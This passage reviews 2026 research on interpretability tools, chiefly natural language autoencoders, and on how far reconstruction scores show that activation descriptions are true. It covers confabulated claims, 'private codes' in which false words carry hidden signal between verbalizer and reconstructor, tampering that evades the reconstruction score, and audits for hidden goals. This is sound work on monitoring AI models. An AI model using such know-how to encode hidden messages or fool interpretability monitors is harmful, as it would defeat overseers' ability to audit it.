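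When annotation takes little effort, researchers can also search for graphs worth studying. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, and a language model selected ten for people to review, two of which were interesting. In one, the prompt described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The model then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it had represented the river before naming it.

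## Theory: what a good reconstruction score can and cannot prove

A label or an attribution graph needs a separate test before anyone can rely on it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) seems to have a built-in test, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) by its reconstructions. A high FVE proves that the text contains information about the activation, because the text is all the reconstructor receives. Several papers from the second half of 2026 give reasons not to conclude from a high FVE that the text is also true.

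### Singling out a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description is sufficient to recover the activation. Their premise is that the training error is the squared distance between two vectors, and calculating it doesn't involve checking the description against the facts. This premise is true by definition, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the method, accept it, writing that nothing in the objective requires a description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

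Šekrst and Geld's next premise is that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. They compare this to a witness whose description lets the police identify a suspect but doesn't establish what he did. They also return to the question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first phrase helps explain how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. If a reconstructor recovered only the concept of Texas, both phrases would get the same score.

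They admit that this example is idealised. A real activation at that point contains much more than Texas, so the two phrases would produce somewhat different vectors. The score may therefore respond to wording about a state's role, and edits to such wording have produced vectors that change a model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld reply that the wording is scored by where it moves the vector, whether or not it is true. In their example of the state active on words like "sorry", someone could replace the claim about softening bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The score would fall only to the extent that the new words move the vector away from the target.

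The last premise is that a false description can single out an activation as well as a true one. This leaves open how often that happens. True descriptions might usually be the easiest way to identify an activation, and deleting true claims about the source text tends to hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld attribute this to the claims' closeness to the truth, because deleting false claims related to the text also hurts reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. But if claims that are close to the truth are usually true, the score is still some evidence. Their argument shows that a high score can't prove a description true, but it doesn't show that the score is unrelated to truth. For claims about what a state does, there is not even deletion evidence, because the experiment covered only claims about the text.

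Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest one reason to trust the verbalizer. It is rewarded for encoding the activation fully, so it may report things that the target model would conceal. Šekrst and Geld answer that even a full encoding may identify the state without describing what that state does. This seems right, although a full encoding would at least make it harder to omit a fact that the target model would conceal.

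Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them with other methods, as they did in their own case studies. Šekrst and Geld object that this works best when the answer is already known, which is when it is least needed. An auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden goal has no known answer to compare the description with. Šekrst and Geld go too far when they call the safeguard unavailable in such cases, because they propose a check that doesn't need a known answer. A researcher edits a claim about the state's role and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives that claim no support. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld also want users to list claims that identify a state separately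 from claims about its role, so that readers know which ones the score can support.

### Why a true statement can earn no reward

The score can also fail to reward true information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, prove this for NLAs that scale both the activation h and the reconstruction u to length 1. The squared error is then 2 − 2 (h · u), where h · u is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The verbalizer may write the same text for several activations, and the reconstructor has to give one answer for all of them. If m is the average of those activations, then

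average error = 2 − 2 (m · u)

The reconstructor can do nothing about m, so the best it can do is to point u in the same direction. The product m · u then equals the length of m, which gives

lowest possible error = 2 − 2|m|

The lowest achievable error therefore depends only on the average of the activations that go with a text, not on how they are spread around it. This would be true even without scaling. If the reconstruction could have any length, the lowest error would be 1 − |m|², where m is that average.

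Lek and colleagues illustrate the result with an activation that is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The first two rows of the table are their example, and the other two apply the same formula to different texts.

| Text | When the verbalizer writes it | Average activation | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | Always | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | Right or left | (0, 0) | 2 |
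| "Right or up" | Right or up | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |
| "Vertical" | Right only | (1, 0) | 0 |

"Horizontal" is true and rules out half of the possibilities, but it earns no reward because right and left cancel out. "Right or up" also rules out half of them, and it cuts the error by more than two-thirds. In the last row, the verbalizer writes "vertical" only when the activation points right. The statement is always false, but a reconstructor that has learned when the verbalizer writes it can rebuild the activation perfectly. These results illustrate Šekrst and Geld's argument that the reward depends on when the verbalizer uses a text, not on what the text means in English.

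The proof assumes an ideal reconstructor and a verbalizer that has stopped changing, and it doesn't establish how often true information goes unrewarded in practice. Exact cancellation is probably rare in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022 sometimes stored four features in this arrangement. Lek and colleagues propose another training method, Flow-NLA, whose reward depends on the whole range of activations that fit a text. It would reward "horizontal", but they note that it doesn't guarantee faithful descriptions either.

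### What ties the words to their meanings

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit the warm start on Claude's analyses and the KL penalty with keeping descriptions readable. It is unclear whether these two measures also keep descriptions true, and so prevent training from producing a verbalizer that writes "vertical" for "right", unlikely as that may seem.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves that no reconstruction score (FVE), however high, can guarantee what a reader will learn from an NLA's descriptions. Suppose we swap the words "rewarded" and "punished" in everything a trained NLA's verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor swap them back before it reads the text. The reconstructions and the FVE stay the same, but readers now learn the opposite of what the descriptions used to say about rewards. The same is true of any consistent exchange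 of texts. Denamganaï adds that FVE and usefulness to a reader might still be correlated among the NLAs that training actually produces.

The KL penalty discourages such an exchange, because the penalty would increase if the verbalizer began writing "punished" where it had written "rewarded" just after the warm start. But the connection between words and meanings then comes from the warm start. If the warm start taught the verbalizer false statements, the penalty would help to preserve them.

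### An NLA that learned from false statements

Zhang and Turner (2026) tested that case in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* They used Anthropic's released code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 documents. For one NLA, Claude wrote its usual kind of analysis. For another, Claude had to identify the features that mattered for predicting the next words and then write related statements that were completely false. For a document advertising a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that they originated in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Both NLAs were otherwise trained the same way.

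The researchers then had both NLAs describe activations from 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions into claims and scored each on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Zhang and Turner call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the source text, not merely convincing. They avoid "true" because nobody knows what the model was really computing.

| | Usual start | False start |
|---|---|---|
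| FVE after the warm start, from Claude's text | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reconstruction training almost eliminated the difference in FVE, but the NLA with the false start still made only about a tenth as many plausible claims as the other. The training made one NLA very slightly more truthful about the source text and the other much less truthful. This is strong evidence that good reconstruction will not by itself select true descriptions, since claims about the source text should be the easiest to get right.

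The training did remove some kinds of bad text. In another run, the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every analysis, and the verbalizer learned to repeat it. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the sentence disappeared. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the analyses, 9% of descriptions still mentioned the city after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. A sentence that never changes uses some of the 150 available tokens without giving the reconstructor any information. Training does not favor removing a false statement that varies with the activation, because such a statement can give the reconstructor a lot of information.

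Zhang and Turner offer two explanations for the high FVE of the NLA with the false start. One, which would make the result less surprising, is that the reconstruction relied mostly on a few true details. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the source text correctly, even when told to write only falsehoods, and an NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each normal analysis, the one about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The other explanation is that the false statements were related to the source text in a regular way, which the reconstructor learned to decode. Under either explanation, someone who saw only the FVE could not tell that nearly all the claims were false.

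The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's setup for that model. Even the NLA with the usual start was right about the text far less often than Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, although the Opus NLA had an FVE of only 0.61. FVEs for different models are hard to compare, so this difference is weaker evidence than the comparison within Qwen. Zhang and Turner say that if their results hold at larger scale, they cast doubt on the usefulness of NLAs.

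### Picking the true account from a line-up

If the FVE can't measure what a reader learns, researchers need another test, and Denamganaï proposes a line-up. A language model reads a conversation and writes a short, true account of one aspect of it, such as what the user asked for. It then writes up to eight false versions that change one or two claims, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". An outside reader receives the NLA's description of an activation from the conversation and must pick the true account. In the main experiments, the reader was another language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, standing in for a person.

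The score is the share of rivals that the reader ranks below the true account, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. But a line-up can give away its answer, for instance if all the rivals sound slightly odd, so Denamganaï repeats the test with a description from a different conversation. The result is the floor, or what the reader can achieve without relevant evidence. The final measure is how much of the distance from the floor to a perfect score the right description covers:

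gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

With Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the reader scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, a gain of 12% (0.052 of a possible 0.437). For Gemma 3 12B, the gain was 26%. When the reader had the conversation instead of the description, the gain was over 99% for both models. In an easier line-up, where the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, the reader scored 0.857 with the Qwen descriptions. The descriptions contained enough to identify the conversation but usually not enough to determine its details, as one would expect from training that rewards only reconstruction.

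The low gain may have causes other than the verbalizer. Each description covered a single activation near the end of a conversation, and that activation may not have contained the details in question. A linear probe on the same Qwen activations gained only 17%, and its gain fell to a statistically insignificant 5% when Denamganaï reworded the true account. The near-perfect result with the full conversation was also partly due to a filter, which had removed rival accounts that a language model couldn't reject after reading the conversation. Other ways of turning activations into text did no better. For Gemma, the gain was 19% with an activation oracle, which received only a generic request to describe the text, and at most 7% with the logit lens.

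A second version of the test concerns the model's own processing. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. Denamganaï also ran each question without the hint to see whether the hint changed the answer. The line-up had two accounts, one saying that the hint caused the answer and the other that the model would have given it anyway, and the conversation alone isn't enough to tell which is true.

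Here the activations contained the information. On questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a linear probe ranked a case where the hint mattered above one where it didn't 73% of the time for Qwen and 87% for Gemma. The probe could have used a shortcut, because hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, but it still scored 84% for Qwen on a small set of questions where every hint was wrong. Readers of the NLA descriptions gained at most 8%, and none of the descriptions mentioned a hint. This is better evidence that the verbalizer failed than the first line-up provided, although it covers only two models and one token position.

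A line-up requires someone to know which account is true. Running the question again without the hint showed this, but no equally simple rerun can check claims about what a model plans or intends, and Denamganaï does not test such claims.

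## Checking the explanations claim by claim

Denamganaï's line-ups measure what a reader can learn from a whole description. Researchers can also split a description into single claims and compare each one with the text the target model had processed up to that point. For example, if a description contains the claim that the text is a Korean chronicle and a quotation from it, anyone with the text can check both. This comparison doesn't require access to the model's internal state, and a language model can apply it to thousands of claims.

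### Themes, names and quotations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 this way. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, extracted the checkable claims from each description, checked them against the text and sorted them by how specific they were. The researchers found Haiku generally reliable, although it sometimes put a claim in the wrong category. The examples below come from a text about Korean historical records. The percentages come from Zhang and Turner's *How robust are natural language autoencoders* and cover all the texts in the experiment.

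| Kind of claim | Example | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The content concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named person or thing | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | A supposed quotation from the text | 24% |

Most of the false claims were still related to the subject. For instance, according to the NLA's description, the Korean text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the dynasty's official annals, but the text didn't mention them. A reader could still have correctly concluded from the description that the text was about Korean court records.

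The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Recurrence is a convenient filter, but the ten descriptions are not independent, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information and the same verbalizer describes them all. A wrong guess that the verbalizer often makes about Korean history could therefore recur too.

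Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which gives another clue to which claims are true. But within a single text the pattern was so noisy that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat with further training, though it might have been expected to fall if true claims help reconstruction more.

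### Mostly unsupported but still informative

Lek and colleagues checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, split each description into claims and labeled each one as supported by the text, contradicted by it, or unsupported, meaning the text gave no evidence either way. It had to quote the relevant passage for each "supported" or "contradicted" label.

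In a separate test, the same model received only the description and answered questions about the text. Twelve classification tasks covered properties such as topic, sentiment and tense. In another task, it had to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Correct classifications | Correct continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 79% | 98% |
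| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 85% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 86% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 83% | 99% |

A description can be false and still informative. In one example, the source text identified Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a reader would correctly conclude that the text was about somebody's real name.

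Knowing the topic is enough for many of these tasks, so Lek and colleagues also used 658 pairs of similar texts that gave different answers to the same question. They illustrate this with "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", which differ on who lent the book. Without a description, the judge could only guess between the two answers. With a description, it typically gave the right answer a probability of 60–67% just after the warm start and 68–82% late in training. Reconstruction training therefore adds information about the particular text to the descriptions.

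When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs for three models, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims in the descriptions rose along with the FVE. An index combining this share with a count of writing defects had a correlation with the FVE of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated. Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction has to come with more confabulation.

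The increase agrees with the fall in plausible claims that Zhang and Turner measured on Qwen, but not with the flat rate for Anthropic's Claude NLAs. The Claude models are probably much larger than most of these open models, which may explain the difference, but the groups also used different texts and judges.

### Changing one claim at a time

A claim check shows whether a statement fits the text, but not whether it contributed to the reconstruction. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this by changing one claim in a description to a false alternative and leaving the rest alone. The reconstructor then produced a vector from each version. Dingeto scored each vector by its similarity to the original activation:

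r = (c − f) / (1 − f)

Here c is the cosine between the reconstruction and the activation, and f is the average cosine when the description belongs to a different activation. A score of r = 0 is chance and r = 1 is perfect. If changing a claim lowers r by more than a chosen threshold, the reconstruction depends on that claim. For example, if the threshold is 0.05 and r falls from 0.84 to 0.83, the claim counts as having no effect.

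Dingeto applied this flip test to 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The descriptions had an average score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims passed a threshold of 0.05, with 4.2% passing at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. The edits had to be very precise, because one language model used to write them often changed the surrounding words too, which made about seven times as many claims seem to matter. The final results used a different model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

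The 2% figure is a lower bound because reconstruction isn't very sensitive to single claims. In a related control, Dingeto knew that the activation contained a certain topic, but the reconstruction score identified it only 28% of the time. If the flip test missed claims at the same rate, the true figure would be 7 or 8%. This correction is rough, but it suggests that most specific claims would still have no detectable effect.

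One likely reason is that the activation often doesn't contain the details. Linear probes on single activations scored about 6% for specific facts and about 18% for the general subject, on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect accuracy. A probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so this doesn't prove that the details were absent. But their absence would explain why NLAs get themes right more often than names and quotations, and why changing an invented name usually makes no difference to the reconstruction.

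### False words that carry information

Dingeto also found false claims that the reconstruction did depend on. The experiment used a small model trained from scratch on 120,000 artificial stories. Each story filled in a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, chosen from lists of 8 to 20 words. Dingeto recorded the activation after the name, place and object appeared but before the activity and ending, so the activation could not contain the activity or ending.

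One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass, and later Mia juggled and found a bead. The NLA described it as a story about Mia at the market with a mirror, where she later paints and finds a shell. The description's reconstruction score was 0.94.

| Word in the description | Word in the story | Fall in score when Dingeto changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
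| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The only true claim made almost no difference, while three of the false ones mattered. "Paint" is the most revealing of these, because the story had not yet mentioned Mia's activity. The reconstructor must have learned to treat the word as a sign of something else in the activation. Dingeto calls this a private code, meaning false wording that the verbalizer and reconstructor have come to use as a signal. Private codes developed in all five runs of the standard training, across two kinds of artificial text.

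Dingeto then gave the same descriptions to a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. If the new reconstructor had simply been worse, the true claims should have lost their effect too.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their Claude NLAs for hidden codes by rewording the descriptions, and found little evidence of any. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or condensing the text to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but those changes also remove information. On the released Qwen NLA, Dingeto likewise found that a paraphrase kept 89% of the reconstruction score, while masking the content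 words left only 4%.

These results are compatible with private codes because the two tests detect different things. Paraphrasing would destroy a code that depended on word order or the choice between synonyms, but not one in which "market" stands for a forest. Even if the explanation were translated into French, "market" would become "marché", which a reconstructor that reads French could decode in the same way. The paraphrase test is therefore good evidence only against codes in the wording.

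To find private conventions, researchers can have an outside reconstructor read the descriptions, as Denamganaï did in the line-up test for two released NLAs. For Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from another family of NLAs did no worse than the one trained with the verbalizer. For Gemma 3 12B, the original reconstructor did better as long as the line-up contained the true account in its original wording, which suggests that the pair had developed some private conventions. Both NLAs did badly in the line-ups, so private conventions can't be the main cause of the poor results.

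Codes therefore seem to play a smaller part in released NLAs than in Dingeto's stories. The artificial setting of the stories made it easy for codes to develop, because the verbalizer had only a few words to choose from and filled in every part of the template, even when the activation couldn't contain the answer.

### Rewarding truer descriptions

Some simple remedies had little effect. Dingeto sampled five descriptions of each activation and had a judge choose the most truthful, but this lowered the share of false claims only from 75% to 69%. When the verbalizer was rewarded for claims that affected the reconstruction, it learned to merge and rearrange sentences in ways that raised the reward but didn't change the results of the flip test.

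The Flow-NLA method of Lek and colleagues changes the reconstruction task so that true statements like "horizontal" can earn a reward. The researchers add random noise to the activation and give the reconstructor the noisy version and the description. The reconstructor has to work out what the noise was, and the verbalizer earns more if its description helps across a range of noise levels. In the researchers' example with four directions, if a noisy activation lies between right and up, "horizontal" now helps because it rules out up.

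| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary NLA | The same, Flow-NLA | Correct classifications, ordinary NLA | The same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 61% | 84% | 84% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81% | 73% | 78% | 78% |

Writing defects also fell by between a third and a half. On the task of predicting whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, the score fell slightly for Qwen (two points) and Apertus (four points), but rose by two points for Gemma. Lek and colleagues caution that the training runs differed in other ways, which makes it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new reward.

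Even with Flow-NLA, well over half of the claims had no support in the text. The method mainly stops confabulation from increasing, leaving it near or below its level after the warm start. This suggests the warm start causes much of the problem. At that stage, the verbalizer has to imitate analyses full of specific details, whether or not the activation contains those details, so it may learn to guess.

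A more direct approach is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B for 500 steps in the usual way and then for 50 more with an extra reward. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the source text and four sampled continuations of it, and gave the description a score s from 1 to 9 for accuracy. The researchers then added this amount to the reconstruction reward:

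0.0213 × (s − 5) / 4

A score of 9 adds 0.0213 to the reward and a score of 1 subtracts the same amount. The researchers chose this small value so that accuracy would account for about half of the variation in reward. The descriptions became substantially more accurate about the text and only slightly vaguer.

When Bazzani and Mossing instead penalised false claims throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by saying little. One source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed it at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the penalty was correct but much less specific, describing an academic event or presentation, probably at a university and involving Korean language or culture.

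Even the short version made the NLA less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had added to the target model's activations with a steering vector. Such a concept is in the model's internal state but not in the text, so a reward for agreeing with the text does not train the verbalizer to report it. Auditors often care most about these cases, so this drop matters more than its size alone suggests.

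*Faithful Activation Verbalization* takes a different approach, called AVPO. The verbalizer tries to rebuild a source text of at most 64 tokens from the activation at its last token. A separate model then answers questions using only the rebuilt text, so a user can see what each answer is based on. During training, the verbalizer makes eight attempts for each activation. The researchers score these for overall meaning, details, and matching names and numbers, and train the verbalizer to prefer better attempts to worse ones.

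*Faithful Activation Verbalization* compares this method with several others on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. Each method's score is the average grade, from 0 to 1, for answers about the gist and details of the text.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.03 |
| SelfIE | 0.12 |
| Activation oracle | 0.42 |
| AVPO, before preference training | 0.46 |
| LatentQA | 0.48 |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | 0.49 |
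| AVPO | 0.61 |

Each method used the layer that suited it best, and the comparison didn't include an NLA. The comparison also favours AVPO, because Qwen3-32B both supplied the training rewards and graded the final answers.

One test used short summaries of patients' notes, which were unlike the training texts. AVPO invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, while the three trained question-answering methods did so in 87–99%. But it gave the right name in only 3%, compared with 1–9% for the others, so its main advantage was usually leaving the name out. A likely explanation is the separate answering step, because a model that reads a rebuilt text with no name in it can decline to give one. Preference training doesn't explain the result, since the version without it invented names even less often, in 6% of cases.

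Preference training also had drawbacks. The share of highly repetitive outputs rose from under 1% to 28%. In the patient summaries, AVPO gave the patient's sex correctly 70% of the time, no better than answering without any information. The question-answering methods were almost always right.

### Training the target model instead

If an activation doesn't contain a detail, a better verbalizer can't report it except by guessing. Dingeto therefore proposes RECAP, which changes the target model so that its activations do contain certain chosen facts. During training, simple linear predictors read one of the model's layers and try to recover those facts, such as which words from a list have appeared recently. Their error becomes part of what the model learns to reduce:

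total error = next-token error + w × predictors' error

The weight w sets how much the chosen facts matter compared with the model's ordinary task. This worked with the artificial stories. Newly trained NLAs stated the chosen facts correctly nearly every time, the private codes disappeared, and the model's next-token predictions were hardly any worse.

The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. When a new verbalizer named words from the list, it was right 44–46% of the time, compared with 6% for a version of the model without RECAP. A new linear probe recovered the same facts much more reliably. Given one true and one false claim from the verbalizer, the probe ranked the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Dingeto concludes that the verbalizer should be used to generate claims and the probe to check them.

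With RECAP, the probe is also better than the reconstruction score at detecting deliberate tampering with a description. Dingeto replaced true words with false ones, choosing the replacements that least affected the reconstruction score. These lowered the score about 87% less than randomly chosen false words would have, so the score was nearly useless for detecting them. The probe still ranked true words above false ones 95% of the time with RECAP, but only 51% of the time without it.

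RECAP worsens a model's predictions more when the model has to keep more facts readable. Pythia's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, rose by about 1% for 64 words, which is within the margin of error, and by 15–22% for 512 words. The improvement from RECAP also fades quickly, and most of it had gone after 250 further training steps without the predictors. Developers would therefore have to keep using RECAP through later stages of training. They also can't add it to a finished model without training that model again.

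RECAP also gave no advantage for words outside the list, and an auditor looking for an unknown problem may not know which facts to list. Even for listed facts, a successful check shows only that the model stores the information. When Dingeto altered the stored content, the model's behaviour barely changed, so the model may not have been using that content.

### Claims about the model's thinking

All these methods judge claims by comparing them with the text or with facts taken from it, so none can check a claim that the model is planning a rhyme or suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their confabulation results apply only to claims about the input. Lek and colleagues' judge skipped claims about hidden computation, and Bazzani and Mossing instructed their judge to give no credit or penalty for claims about the model's inner state.

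Auditors could assume that the claims they can't check are about as unreliable as those they can. Denamganaï cites an evaluation in which researchers found that nearly every NLA description they examined contained a claim contradicted by the surrounding context, so they put little trust in the claims they couldn't verify. This is a sensible starting point, but the error rates could differ. A model's general view of its situation might affect much of the activation, as a theme does, and so be easier to report than a surname. On the other hand, training that rewards agreement with the text doesn't correct false claims about the model's thinking.

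Agreement with the text can also be the wrong standard. A judge who saw only the prompt for the carrot couplet would find no more support for the greedy rabbit in the NLA's description than for the white jacket. But Claude Opus 4.6 went on to end the couplet with "rabbit", so the rabbit claim was probably the most useful part of the description.

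## Experiments that change the model's internal state

Researchers can find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit" by experimenting on the model, but not from the source text. If an activation contains this plan, replacing "rabbit" with another word inside the activation should change the rhyme. More generally, researchers can test the claim that a state represents X by changing only X and checking whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

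The explanation has to predict a specific new answer. A changed answer is weak evidence by itself, because almost any large disturbance will stop a model from giving its usual one. The evidence is much stronger if the model gives the new answer that the explanation predicted. Failed predictions are harder to interpret, because the researchers may have changed the right state at the wrong layer, or the model may have another way to reach the same answer.

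### Replacing Texas with California

In the attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to the Dallas question, two main branches lead to "say Austin". One runs from "Dallas" through "Texas", and the other from "capital" through "say a capital". But the graph describes a replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested these steps on Claude itself. They chose the labels and groups of features before measuring any effects.

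The researchers first suppressed one group of features at a time, setting the features to a negative multiple of their original strength. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Claude named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", Claude's answers were no longer capitals.

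They then ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". This shows that the later layers can turn a state into its capital. The suppression experiments are better evidence that Claude did this in the original case, because strong "California" features might have produced "Sacramento" even if Claude had originally reached "Austin" by a shortcut. Similar swaps also worked for places that aren't US states, although some needed a stronger intervention.

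Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiments is automatic, because the researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which forces direct effects before that layer to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to Claude's answers, which the method doesn't fix in advance. Šekrst and Geld treat the Dallas case as the best available standard for a similar reason. The features belong to the replacement model, but the answer comes from Claude itself, so a wrong explanation could fail the test. The result also extends beyond Dallas, since Birardi and Paulo's automated groups produced similar switches for most other states.

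### Labels that predicted little

The labels that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), did badly in tests of this kind. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* examined 300 of them, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 with simulation scores of at least 0.8.

The researchers first tested whether each label predicted when its neuron was active. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fitted the label. On average, 64% of the words that fitted a label activated its neuron (precision), and 50% of the words that activated a neuron fitted its label (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was

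2 × 0.64 × 0.50 / (0.64 + 0.50) = 0.56

Labels from randomly chosen neurons scored 0, so GPT-4's labels did contain information, but they were still wrong very often. For example, a neuron labeled "years, specifically four-digit years" was active on 1959 but not on 2003, and was also active in a sentence about revamping a website.

Vague wording makes such errors harder to count. For example, the label "mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. More than 30% of the labels in the full collection contain the phrase "related to". The researchers excluded ambiguous sentences from the test, but anyone who uses the labels will have to decide what each one covers.

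The causal test used prompts whose answers depend on the concept named in the neuron's label. In the paper's example, the model reads "The year after 2023 is" and should answer 2024. The researchers run the same prompt with the year 2000, record the neuron's activity, and copy it into the run with 2023. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001.

They found no task in which changing a single neuron had this kind of effect, so they changed groups of neurons with labels about the same concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked a layer's neurons by how well GPT-4's labels matched the concept, and replaced the activity of the top 1%, then 6%, 12% and so on. This changed the answers about as often as replacing randomly chosen neurons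 did, except for neurons with labels about numbers, which changed them more often.

The researchers also ranked the neurons by how closely their activity followed the relevant words in the test prompts. Neurons chosen this way had much larger effects. In the first layer, the top 20% accounted for 80% of the effect of replacing the whole layer. The test could therefore detect neurons with a causal role, which GPT-4's labels had mostly failed to find. The comparison somewhat favors the activity-based ranking, because it used the test prompts themselves.

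These results suggest that labels are a poor guide to which neurons to edit. Some labels may still be accurate, since GPT-4 described only when each neuron was active. If a model spreads a concept over hundreds of neurons, each can have an accurate label and very little effect. Newer labels have done better. Tigges and colleagues used them to reverse most of the recoverable damage from switching neurons off.

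### Describing what a feature does

A label can also describe a feature's effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly in sentences about competition in business and finance. When active, it makes the model more likely to write about war. Someone labelling the feature would need both facts to guess that it is for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

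VocabProj and TokenChange are two ways of finding a feature's effects. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does with an activation, and lists the 50 tokens that the feature promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most. TokenChange holds the feature at a high value on 32 short prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. GPT-4o mini then writes a label from either list. Both methods take much less computing power than searching a large collection of text for passages that activate the feature.

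To test a label, the researchers amplified the labeled feature while the model continued openings such as "I think". They also amplified two random features to produce two other sets of texts. A judge model then had to pick the set that matched the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

Across about 12,000 features and neurons in four models, labels based on effects usually did better in this test than labels based on activating texts. The ranking reversed when the test was to predict which sentences would activate the feature. Some gaps were as large as 15–30%. Labels based on both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests, and for Gemma 2 they beat the best single method by 6–10%.

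Each kind of label has an advantage in the test that resembles the method used to make the label. For example, TokenChange and the test of its labels both start by amplifying a feature, so a good result doesn't establish what the feature does at ordinary strength. Even with the better labels, the judge chose correctly only about 66% of the time for features in the residual stream and 45–50% for those in the feed-forward parts.

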